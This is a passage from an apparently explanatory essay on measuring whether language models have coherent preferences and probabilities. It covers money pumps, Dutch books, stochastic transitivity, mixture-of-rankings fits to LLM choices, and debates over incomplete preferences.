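The trader in the money pump index is imaginary, but researchers have also constructed exploitative deals for language models. Andrews, Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper reported in 2025 that intransitive preferences in these models allow money pumps, and that incoherent probabilities allow Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Their approach starts from a model's stated rankings and builds trades around them, so it is closer to the academic's three trades than to the office assistant's shopping. They also proposed correcting a model's answers after it has given them.

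For beliefs, the size of the best Dutch book is an easier measure of incoherence to interpret. The person who is 60 per cent confident both of rain and of no rain would pay 60 cents for each of two $1 bets, one on each outcome. She pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents on $2 of bets, or 10 cents per dollar staked. Each of her probabilities is also 10 points from the nearest coherent one, and the two numbers always match if we measure distance by the largest change to any one probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges, with 14 overlapping questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, though the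 more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, questions that linked two stocks or several days increased the profit, and irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase it about tenfold. One of the most damaging was the user saying that their gut feeling was around 70 per cent. Asking all 14 questions at once nearly eliminated the incoherence, so the model could give coherent probabilities when the related questions appeared together.

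### Is more always better?

The indices for purchases assume that an agent wants more of the goods it buys. Suppose the office assistant actually wants people to drink less caffeine, but must spend its whole $10 budget each week. It gives each basket this utility:

utility = −(coffees² + teas²)

In week 1 the assistant's best option is 4 coffees and 2 teas, with a utility of −20. Five coffees and no tea would give −25, and so would 3 coffees and 4 teas. In week 2 its best option is 2 coffees and 4 teas. These are the same purchases as in the original example, and the assistant chose them by maximising a utility function. It buys more of the more expensive drink because that uses up the money faster. Its cost-efficiency index is still 0.8, though, and its money pump index is 0.2.

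The mistake was to infer that the assistant preferred its basket to a cheaper one. That follows only if the assistant could have spent less, or would have welcomed whatever the spare $2 could buy. Chen and colleagues made GPT-3.5 choose from the budget line, so it couldn't leave points unspent, and Andrews's solution to the problem of ties also requires the agent to spend everything. The assumption that more is better is reasonable for money but less so for food. A model that disliked only meat could still score 1 by spending every point on tomatoes, but one that disliked both goods could look incoherent.

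Researchers can't simply drop the assumption, because the emptiness problem would return. Any purchases would fit an agent that was indifferent between all baskets, so every agent would score 1.

A trader can also profit from a coherent agent. Suppose an agent that likes coffee buys 4 coffees at $2 each in a week when it has $8, and 2 coffees at $1 each in a week when it has $2. A trader who buys the 4 coffees at $1 each and the 2 coffees at $2 each pays $8 in total and sells them to the agent for $10. The agent hasn't violated GARP, because it couldn't afford 4 coffees in the second week, so Echenique, Lee and Shum's index wouldn't include the trader's $2 profit.

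*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) proposes an index that would count this profit. The index is based on cyclical monotonicity, a stricter condition than GARP that rules out every such profit. The condition suits an agent for whom a dollar is always worth the same, as Ford and colleagues assumed, but an agent with less money in some weeks than in others could violate it without being inconsistent.

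### Who decides what counts as a loss?

The office assistant pays the trader $10 for a basket that would have cost $10 in the shop, so it loses no money compared with shopping for itself. The $4 is what it could have saved by buying each basket in the other week, and it is a loss only if the assistant would rather have had the savings.

The academic with the three contracts loses $60, and Gustafsson takes such losses as evidence that the preferences behind them are irrational. A post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), calls this "by their fruits" reasoning because it judges attitudes by the choices they lead to. But the choices must be judged too, and an incoherent agent's own preferences may not determine whether they were bad.

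The academic preferred what he got in each of his three trades to what he had before, even after paying the $20 fee. The trades also left him $60 poorer, and he prefers having more money to having less. The gains and the loss both rest on his own preferences, so he could ask why he should reform because of the loss and ignore the gains.

One answer is that he directly prefers his original contract to the same contract with $60 less. To claim that he gained overall, we have to add up the three improvements, and someone with cyclic preferences has no right to assume that they add up. So it is reasonable to call the result a loss. But this doesn't settle which preference he should change, and he could also become coherent by no longer caring about $60.

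The objection is harder to answer if the inconsistency involves money. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a mug and $1 when we ask one way, and between the same mug and $2 when we ask another way. If indifference carries over from one comparison to the next, $1 is worth the same to the agent as $2. If this holds however much money the agent has, repeating the reasoning makes any sum worth the same to it as any other. Losing $60 would then be no worse for the agent than losing nothing, so money couldn't measure its incoherence. The agent would also have no more reason to become more coherent than to become less coherent.

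Few people who price a mug inconsistently think that all sums of money are equally good, and they would take $2 over $1 if asked directly. The inconsistency may affect only a few comparisons and leave the rest of an agent's preferences intact. But a researcher who says so is trusting the agent's direct choices between sums of money over the preferences its other choices imply. The agent's choices alone don't justify this judgment about which of its values to take seriously.

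The judgment is easier to defend when the agent is spending someone else's money. If a council's assistant pays three fees and ends up with the park design it started with, the council has lost money by its own standards, whatever the assistant values. The dollar loss then measures what the assistant's incoherence costs the council. That can differ from how incoherent the assistant is, since the same cycle would cost more if the council let the assistant pay higher fees.

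## Can incoherent preferences be told apart from noise?

An assistant can give cyclic answers about three parks for several reasons. It might have one coherent ranking but sometimes make mistakes. It might switch between several coherent rankings. Or it might really prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Asking the same questions many times helps separate these explanations because they often, though not always, produce different win rates.

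### Transitivity for win rates

Ordinary transitivity applies to preferences that an agent either has or lacks. Researchers need another version for win rates, and they have several to choose from. Suppose A beats B in 70 per cent of trials and B beats C in 80 per cent. The versions differ on how often A must then beat C:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires at least 50 per cent.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires more than 70 per cent, the lower of the other two win rates.
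- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80 per cent, the higher of the two.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives the formal definitions. Write p(A,B) for the rate at which A beats B, and suppose that p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2. Then:

weak: p(A,C) ≥ 1/2

strong: p(A,C) ≥ the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C)

Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that the agent's majority choices contain no cycle, so it treats a win rate of 51 per cent the same as one of 100 per cent. The strong version also uses the sizes of the win rates. If A is slightly better than B, and B is much better than C, then the gap between A and C is the largest, so the agent should find choosing between those two easiest. This makes sense if the agent scores every option on one scale and is equally unsure of every score.

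*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) calls strong stochastic transitivity a very demanding condition and shows that an agent can fail it while being as rational as a random chooser can be. Statisticians still have a practical reason to assume it. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that the strong version allows good estimates of win rates from limited data, while the weak and moderate versions are too loose to allow meaningful ones.

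### Coherent rankings that produce a cycle

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine Jim, a doctoral student who meets his adviser three times a week. Each time, he offers her two of three places to meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, and she picks the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre just as often, so Jim begins to doubt her rationality.

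Her explanation is that she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day:

| Day | Her ranking | Alumni centre (A) or library (B) | Library (B) or coffee shop (C) | Coffee shop (C) or alumni centre (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |

Her win rates form a cycle even though every choice followed a coherent ranking, so they violate weak stochastic transitivity. The same is true of the pooled answers of an assistant that changes its ranking between conversations. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in the eighteenth century for three voters, whose majority decisions can form a cycle even if no single voter's preferences do.

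Switching between rankings can't produce every set of win rates, however. Consider the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any ranking agrees with at most two of them, because agreeing with all three would be a cycle. So if every choice follows some ranking, and the chance of using each ranking doesn't depend on which pair is on offer, the three win rates can't add up to more than 2:

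p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

This is the triangle inequality. Since p(C,A) = 1 − p(A,C), researchers usually write it as p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1. The adviser's win rates add up to exactly 2, which is the limit. An agent with win rates of 0.8 around the cycle has a total of 2.4, which no mixture of rankings can explain.

The excess over 2 roughly measures incoherence. Suppose the agent follows either a ranking or the cycle on each trial. A ranking contributes at most 2 to the total and the cycle contributes 3, so if the total is 2.4, the agent follows the cycle on at least 40 per cent of trials.

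Jim thinks of moving to Bob's adviser, who picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. His majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C. But 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, so he can't be switching between rankings. If he were, he would have to pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The weak version of transitivity and the triangle inequality therefore give opposite verdicts on the two advisers:

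| Agent | p(A,B), p(B,C), p(A,C) | Weak | Strong | Fits a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | No | No | Yes |
| Bob's adviser | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent with 0.8 round the cycle | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | No | No | No |
| Coin-flipper | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that makes every choice by coin flip passes every test. Its win rates match those of an agent that ranks the options A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half, so win rates alone can't distinguish an agent with no preference between the options from one with two opposite rankings.

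### Do people have cyclic preferences?

The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people have intransitive preferences. He used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. From 18 volunteers, he selected eight students who seemed prone to cycles and had them choose between each pair of gambles 20 times. He treated the gamble a student chose more often as the one they preferred, so he was testing weak stochastic transitivity. The study became the standard evidence for intransitive preferences in people.

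As Jim's adviser shows, failing that test doesn't establish cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore reanalysed the data using the triangle inequality. With up to five options, win rates fit a mixture of rankings exactly when they satisfy this inequality. Six of the eight students had win rates that violated it, but chance could easily produce violations with 20 trials per pair, and only one student's violation was statistically significant.

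They then examined 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students, this time without selecting them, and added two more sets of gambles. Two of the resulting 54 data sets showed significant violations, both from the same student. The clearest exception was an older study in which 4 of 12 birds had significant violations.

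Counting cyclic triples would have given very different results. The researchers sorted each student's answers into 20 rounds, each with one choice per pair, and counted the cycles in each round. Someone choosing by coin flip would average 50 cycles across the 200 triples. One student had 49 cycles and still fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly, while the student with the significant violations had fewer, 29 and 46.

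These results are weaker evidence of coherence than they may seem. Failing to reject transitivity doesn't show that an agent is transitive, just as a short trial that finds no side effects doesn't show that a drug is safe. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) instead assumes that transitivity fails until the data show otherwise, though only for the weak version. Regenwetter's group checked their test on 1,000 simulated agents whose win rates they drew at random from outside the limits, and it detected violations in 77 per cent of them. But random win rates tend to be very incoherent, and a mild cycle in a person's preferences would be harder to detect.

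Economists have since argued for the opposite conclusion. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) combine choices with response times, since people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. From two datasets, they conclude that a substantial share of transitivity violations reflect intransitive preferences, and that no model of transitive preferences with noisy choices can explain them. Their method has no obvious equivalent for a language model that answers with one token, because producing a token takes about as long for an easy question as for a hard one.

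### Testing language models against a single scale

Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around one set of scores could explain the inconsistencies of seven language models. Their test has four steps:

1. Order the 50 items in a task by their average win rate against all the others.
2. Take every three items in that order and calculate how far the win rate of the highest over the lowest falls short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires. Average these shortfalls.
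3. Fit a curve that predicts the win rate for any two items from the gap between their average win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as a larger gap never lowers the predicted win rate.
4. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the curve, and check how often their average shortfall is as large as the real one.

The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. This remained true when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed, so position bias can't be the whole explanation.

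The size of the excess varied widely. It was about 9 percentage points on the Moral Machine dilemmas for OLMo 3 7B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 0.02 percentage points on city populations for Qwen 3.6 35B. Both results are statistically significant, but the second is far too small to matter to anyone using the model.

The paper concludes that no single ordering can explain the answers, whatever the noise, provided the noise is independent and identically distributed. The words "identically distributed" do a lot of work here, because they require the model to be equally unsure about every option. Suppose an assistant scores three parks on a single scale, and its scores vary from one occasion to the next around these averages:

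| Park | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A, a skate park | 1.1 | 3 |
| B, a lawn with flower beds | 1 | 0.1 |
| C, a paved square | 0 | 0.1 |

If the scores follow normal distributions, the win rates are:

- p(A,B) = Φ(0.1/√(3² + 0.1²)) ≈ 0.51
- p(B,C) = Φ(1/√(0.1² + 0.1²)) ≈ 1.00
- p(A,C) = Φ(1.1/√(3² + 0.1²)) ≈ 0.64

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C in almost every trial, but A wins only 64 per cent of them. The assistant has one scale and one ranking of the averages, but it violates the condition because the value it gives skate parks varies so much between trials.

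The test doesn't rule out the single-utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models, because that model gives each option its own noise level. The test also uses the gap between two items' average win rates to approximate the gap between their scores, which works best when the scores are close together. A language model with very strong preferences might fail the test partly because the approximation is less accurate.

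### How many rankings does a model have?

Chawla and colleagues propose that the inconsistencies arise because a model holds several coherent rankings and draws one each time it compares two items. They call this a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest that it comes from training on text by millions of authors with incompatible values.

Their mixture starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method in which each option has a score and the gap between two scores sets the win rate. Each ranking in the mixture has its own scores and its own chance α of tossing a coin instead, because models sometimes refuse to choose and then pick at random. Within one ranking, the win rate of option i over option j is:

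p(i,j) = α/2 + (1 − α) × e^(score of i) / (e^(score of i) + e^(score of j))

For example, an option that scores 1 higher than another wins about 73 per cent of the time if α is 0 and about 68 per cent if α is 0.2. The win rate for the whole model is the average over its rankings, weighted by how often it uses each.

The researchers allowed up to five rankings and summarised the fit with an effective number, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 3 if three rankings share it equally:

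| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

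\* The fitting procedure did not settle down properly.

The numbers close to five are the least certain. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, and it could not report more than five.

Adding rankings makes a model more flexible, so it will match the data it was fitted to more closely even if the extra rankings aren't real. The researchers therefore hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers to them. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking. It improved predictions most on the Moral Machine and half-life questions, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations.

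Some rankings are easy to interpret. People's choices on the Moral Machine questions fell into one group that protected children and pregnant women (59 per cent), another that protected doctors, executives and people obeying the law (26 per cent), and a small remainder. Gemma 4 31B showed only the first pattern. Gemma 3 12B's rankings made less sense, and one protected pregnant women but sacrificed a child in a stroller.

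The factual tasks suggest that a model may produce several rankings because it is confused. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. The researchers call this structured confusion, since only one ranking of cities by population is correct. The skate park example looks very similar. The assistant's shifting opinion of the skate park (A) produces the ranking A, B, C 51 per cent of the time, B, C, A 36 per cent of the time, and B, A, C 13 per cent of the time. We could describe this as three rankings or as one ranking in which A's place is uncertain, and the win rates would be the same. So a model with an effective number of 2 may not have two sets of values.

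Extra rankings also don't explain all of the inconsistency. In eight of the 28 combinations in the table, the method found just one ranking, yet the earlier test had rejected a single scale for all eight. For OLMo's answers about half-lives, the effective number of rankings is 1.00, but the shortfall was nearly 8 percentage points larger than expected, one of the largest figures in the study. Uneven noise or real cycles might account for this.

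Chawla and colleagues mention that cycles can also arise when an agent compares options on several dimensions, as Fred did with taste and money, but they compared their mixture of rankings only with single rankings. They tested the fitting method only on simulated agents that had such a mixture, so we don't know how many rankings it would fit to an agent with cyclic preferences. They acknowledge that nobody has checked the rankings against independent evidence, such as a model's written reasoning or its internal activity.

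### Rankings of moral values

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the triangle inequality approach to language models. They used short descriptions of someone violating one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty, and care for others' physical well-being. In one description, a woman throws her cat across the room. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. A model saw two descriptions and had to say which was morally worse.

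Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, ranging from most to least severe, and presented every pair in both orders, so each of the five models produced 12 sets of 21 choices. They took the win rate directly from the probability that the model's first token would be "1" or "2", which avoids the sampling error of asking repeatedly.

They then asked three questions about each set. Does it fit one ranking, with the model following that ranking at least half the time for every pair? Does the model follow one ranking at least 90 per cent of the time for every pair? And could a mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings produce the win rates? The table shows how many of the 12 sets passed:

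| Model | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The 36 sets that fit one ranking can't be luck. Only about one in 400 of the possible patterns of 21 choices contains no cycle, so 60 sets of random choices would probably all contain one. According to the paper's own list of violations, 15 of the other 24 sets had a cycle in just one of their 35 triples, so reversing a single choice would make each of them coherent. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, likewise found that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 were generally transitive,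 with violations only in the versions trained for chat or to follow instructions.

The low score for mixtures appears to contradict Chawla and colleagues, who found that mixtures often predicted answers better than single rankings did. But the two studies asked different questions. Chawla's team asked which of two models fits better, and neither had to fit exactly. Wasson's team asked whether a mixture could reproduce the win rates almost exactly, and that is a very strict test for a model with strong preferences. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C and makes mistakes in 1 per cent of choices between A and B, 1 per cent between B and C, and 3 per cent between A and C. Then:

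0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 = 1.01

The total is above 1, so the model fails, though few people would call it incoherent. Something like this happened to Llama 4, which followed a single ranking at least 90 per cent of the time in one set but still failed the mixture test there. Reporting the distance from the nearest mixture would be more informative than reporting a pass or a fail.

For the same reason, we can't compare these models with the students in Regenwetter's experiment. With 20 trials per pair, a student's choices could fall somewhat outside the limits without a statistically significant result, but a model failed if its exact win rates were outside the limits by 0.01.

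The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. Swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one set, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other. The researchers turned reasoning off in all five models because they needed the first token, and models that think before answering might do better.

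### What averaging hides

Many researchers average a model's answers over wordings and orders before looking for cycles. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's average passed the mixture test, although all 12 of its sets failed it. The average rankings for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the sets that went into them, while GPT-5.2's average matched its ranking at one level of severity.

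Averaging can make win rates that fit no mixture of rankings look as if they do. For example, if a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging over the two orders gives every option a 50% win rate, which fits a mixture perfectly and is the same result a coin-flipper would get. The reverse can't happen, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture.

Averaging can also create cycles. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets of win rates:

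| | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | A, B, C |
| Second set | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | B, C, A |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | None, since C beats A |

Reporting only the average could make a model look more or less coherent than it is in any single set of questions.

### Does a mixture of coherent rankings make an agent coherent?

Win rates that fit a mixture show only that switching between rankings could have produced them. Take an assistant whose win rates are 2/3 round the cycle. It could work in any of these ways:

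| How the assistant works | Chance that its answers about all three pairs form a cycle |
|---|---|
| It draws one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB and keeps it for all three questions | 0 |
| It draws one of those rankings afresh for each question | 1/3 |
| It has cyclic preferences and makes a mistake in a third of its answers | 1/3 |

The 1/3 comes from (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, the chance that all three answers go round the cycle in the same direction. If the assistant draws a new ranking for each question, we can't distinguish its answers from those of an assistant with cyclic preferences and frequent mistakes, however many questions we ask. It also produces cycles more often than a coin-flipper, whose chance is 1/4, so the coherence of its rankings would be little help to a council that had to use its answers.

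A researcher could test whether an assistant keeps its ranking by asking all three questions in one conversation. If the cycles disappeared, that would be some evidence of a stable ranking, but the assistant could instead have made its later answers fit the earlier ones, which it can see. Andrews and Sarkar found that asking for related probabilities together nearly eliminated the inconsistencies between them, but this doesn't show that the model had coherent probabilities all along.

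Suppose the assistant does keep one ranking per conversation. Jim's adviser did much the same, with one ranking per day, and she was coherent because she had a single goal, to walk as little as possible. If we describe her options as "the library after teaching next door" and so on, one ranking covers everything she does. A language model that receives the same prompt twice has no such reason to change its ranking. Only the random draw differs, and if we added the draw to the description of the options, we could describe any agent as coherent, as in the emptiness problem.

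Switching can also be expensive without producing a cycle. For example, an assistant managing a council's choice between two parks might prefer A in half of its conversations and B in the rest. In each new conversation, a contractor offers to switch the plan to the other park for $20. The assistant accepts half the time, so the council loses an average of $10 per conversation for as long as the contractor keeps offering. Two options can't form a cycle, so the assistant would pass every test of transitivity in this section.

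Someone could defend the assistant by saying that each decision was right by the ranking it had at the time. The same could be said of the man who moves his operation to a Tuesday and then pays to move it back. The strength of this defence depends on whether we are judging each conversation or the assistant as a whole. The council pays for all the conversations, so it has reason to measure how much the assistant's rankings vary between them, as well as whether each ranking is coherent.

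## Is an agent with gaps in its preferences incoherent?

An assistant that picks each of two parks half the time might think them equally good, or it might have no view about which is better. Philosophers call the second case a preferential gap. It violates completeness, which requires either a preference or indifference. If completeness is one of the constraints, an assistant that admits it can't rank two parks will score worse than one that makes up an answer.

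### Telling a gap from indifference

A small improvement can distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley starts with two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. Someone indifferent between them will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. Now suppose a collector can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. Adding a dollar to the egg may not make her prefer it to the album. If it doesn't, she wasn't indifferent, because she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and if she were indifferent between the egg and the album, she would also prefer the egg with a dollar to the album.

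Without such a difference, the distinction between gaps and indifference would have no practical content. Gustafsson points out that if we replaced every indifference in a coherent agent's preferences with a gap and changed nothing else, the agent would be no easier to exploit. The test also shows that gaps can appear in behaviour. Even if the collector has to choose every time, her choices can show that a dollar doesn't affect what she chooses.

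Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options when comparing them. On this view, an agent can have a preference between options it has never considered, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored the sum. The agent has a gap only if comparing the options would produce no ranking.

The test relies on transitivity, so an agent that violates transitivity can produce the same pattern without a gap. The coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar looks like the collector if we treat her three-lump cup as an improved version of the one-lump cup. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They also suggest that the pattern is a problem for rational choice only if the agent's preferences are complete, as the coffee drinker's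 are.

Improving each option in turn makes the test stricter. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes someone who has no preference between A and B, between B and an improved A, or between A and an improved B. The coffee drinker doesn't fit this description. Adding two lumps to the two-lump cup gives four, and if she can tell three lumps from one, she can presumably tell four from one. The same holds for any agent that scores options on one scale and misses only differences below a fixed size, provided the improvement adds the same amount to both scores. An agent that finds unlike options harder to compare could still fit Hare's description.

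### A money pump for gaps

Suppose the collector holds the egg. A dealer offers to swap it for the album, and then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. She has no preference in either swap, so she might accept both and end up with the egg she started with and one dollar less. But her preferences don't require her to accept both, and if she stops at the album, she has simply traded the egg for it.

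Gustafsson agrees that this scheme is implausible as exploitation. He argues that the first swap would be the mistake, because that is when she gives up something better than what she may end up with. From this he derives a rule of precaution: take an option if passing it up might leave you with a worse version of it and can't get you anything you prefer. The rule tells the collector to keep her egg, but a second dealer can exploit anyone who follows it:

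| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What the rule tells her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to keep the egg and end the deal | Egg, $1 poorer | She gets offer 2 | Accept, since refusing might leave her with the egg and $2 poorer |
| 2. Pay $2 to keep the egg and end the deal | Egg, $2 poorer | She gets offer 3 | Either, since refusing would lead to the album |
| 3. Swap the egg for the album and end the deal | Album | She gets offer 4 | Accept, since refusing might leave her with the album and $1 poorer |
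| 4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | Album, $1 poorer | She keeps the egg | Either |

Reasoning from the last offer back to the first, she pays $1 for an egg that she could have kept for nothing.

Thornley replies that she can adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has turned down the egg minus $1, she won't take the egg minus $2. If she also turns down the album, she won't take the album minus $1. She can then safely refuse all four offers.

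The academic with cyclic preferences could also have refused every offer, but only by keeping contract A when he preferred C. The collector's policy never makes her act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she knows the offers in advance. She passes up an option only if she could later get something she doesn't consider worse. The policy may then rule out one of two remaining results because it is worse than the option she passed up. She can't prefer that result to the other one, because then both would be worse than the option she passed up, and she wouldn't have passed it up.

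Gustafsson would object that an option the agent has passed up is a sunk cost. But her preferences don't settle which of the remaining options to choose, so something else has to, and her memory of earlier offers seems as good a tie-breaker as any. He also thinks the first swap is irrational even for an agent who is certain that she will break ties safely, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she will in fact do later. That is hard to accept, since someone who knows she will refuse the bad trade has nothing to guard against. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses a puzzle about a scuba holiday and a safari and likewise concludes that agents with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time.

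Another worry is that an agent following the policy would settle on a plan and from then on behave as though its preferences were complete. A critic raised this objection in a discussion of *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, a formal defence of such policies. The author replied that repeated choices don't shrink the set of options the agent may choose under certainty or uncertainty, and shrink it only to a limited extent when the agent is unaware of some possibilities. A collector who has swapped her egg for the album will refuse the egg minus a dollar, as if she preferred the album. On another day she might keep the egg and refuse the album minus a dollar, so a tester who saw only one of those days would miss the gap in her preferences.

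An agent also needs memory to follow this policy. A comment on *Why not subagents* makes the related point that an agent following such a rule must look beyond the current choice. A language model that doesn't remember earlier conversations doesn't know what it turned down in them. The contractor who charged the council's assistant $20 to switch parks could therefore profit from an assistant with a gap in its preferences, even if those preferences contained no contradiction.

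### A measure that doesn't punish gaps

If gaps are permissible, completeness comes off the list of constraints. Cycles can stay on it, because Gustafsson's argument against them doesn't assume completeness.

Some decision theorists replace completeness with a weaker requirement called coherent extendibility. An agent may have gaps in its preferences, but there must be some way to fill them that produces a complete and coherent ranking. An assistant that prefers A to B and has no view about C meets this requirement, since C could be ranked anywhere. An assistant with cyclic preferences fails it, because adding preferences can't remove the contradiction among those it already has.

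We can turn this requirement into a measure with a small change to the count of reversals:

1. Classify the agent's attitude to each pair as a preference, indifference or a gap.
2. For every complete and transitive ranking, count the preferences and indifferences that it contradicts, and ignore the gaps.
3. Take the smallest count.

Elm, the assistant that ranked five parks A, B, C, D, E but picked E over A, scored 1 because reversing one preference would make it coherent. Suppose Elm had no view about A and E and picked E only because it had to pick something. Its other nine preferences fit one ranking, so it would score 0. If Elm instead lacked a preference only between B and C, it would still score 1, because it would prefer A to B, B to E and E to A, which is a cycle.

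An agent could get a perfect score by claiming to have no view on any pair of options, but it would be no help to a council that has to build a park. A researcher should therefore also report the share of pairs that the agent ranks. Combining the two numbers would require deciding how many gaps are as bad as one contradiction, which the coherence constraints don't determine.

The measure is also lenient about some missing preferences. An assistant that prefers A to B and B to C but has no view about how A compares with C scores 0, although every ranking that fits its preferences puts A above C. A stricter measure would also penalise gaps like this one, where every ranking that fits the assistant's preferences puts the two options in the same order.

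### A dollar in one of two boxes

Hare's puzzle of opaque sweetening makes it harder to decide whether to adopt the stricter measure. A fair coin determines which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The collector knows all this but not how the coin landed. The puzzle is whether she should prefer the left box.

If we fill her gaps with any utility function u that fits her preferences, the boxes are worth:

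left = ½ × u(egg and $1) + ½ × u(album and $1)

right = ½ × u(album) + ½ × u(egg)

She prefers each item with a dollar to the same item without one, so the left box is worth more whichever function we choose. In *Take the Sugar*, Hare argues that she should choose the left box. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also supports comparing gambles by their chances of better results, even when some results are not comparable. The left box offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the right box, plus a dollar.

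But suppose the collector learned how the coin had landed. She would be choosing either between the egg with a dollar and the album, or between the album with a dollar and the egg, and she has no preference in either case. It seems strange that she should prefer the left box now if she knows that she would lose this preference on learning the result, whatever it was.

*Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that no decision theory for choices of this kind can satisfy all of a handful of constraints that each look plausible. A researcher who penalised agents for having no preference between the boxes would take a side in this dispute. The more lenient measure avoids this because it counts only contradictions.

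### What a forced choice hides

Most tests of language models would never record a gap in an agent's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives what happens when an agent with such a gap has to choose anyway. The paper is about the people whose choices developers use to train AI systems, but the derivation applies to any agent that chooses in this way.

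They suppose that the agent has two utility functions, which sometimes disagree. When it must choose, it takes a weighted average of the two. The weight on the first function averages t but varies a little from one choice to the next, and a number s controls how steady it is. The probability of choosing x over y is then approximately:

p(x,y) = Φ(average gap / (τ × |first gap − second gap|)), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s

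The first and second gaps are the differences in utility between x and y under the two utility functions, and the average gap weights them by t and 1 − t. The denominator is the amount of noise, which is largest when one function gives x a much higher utility than y and the other does the reverse.

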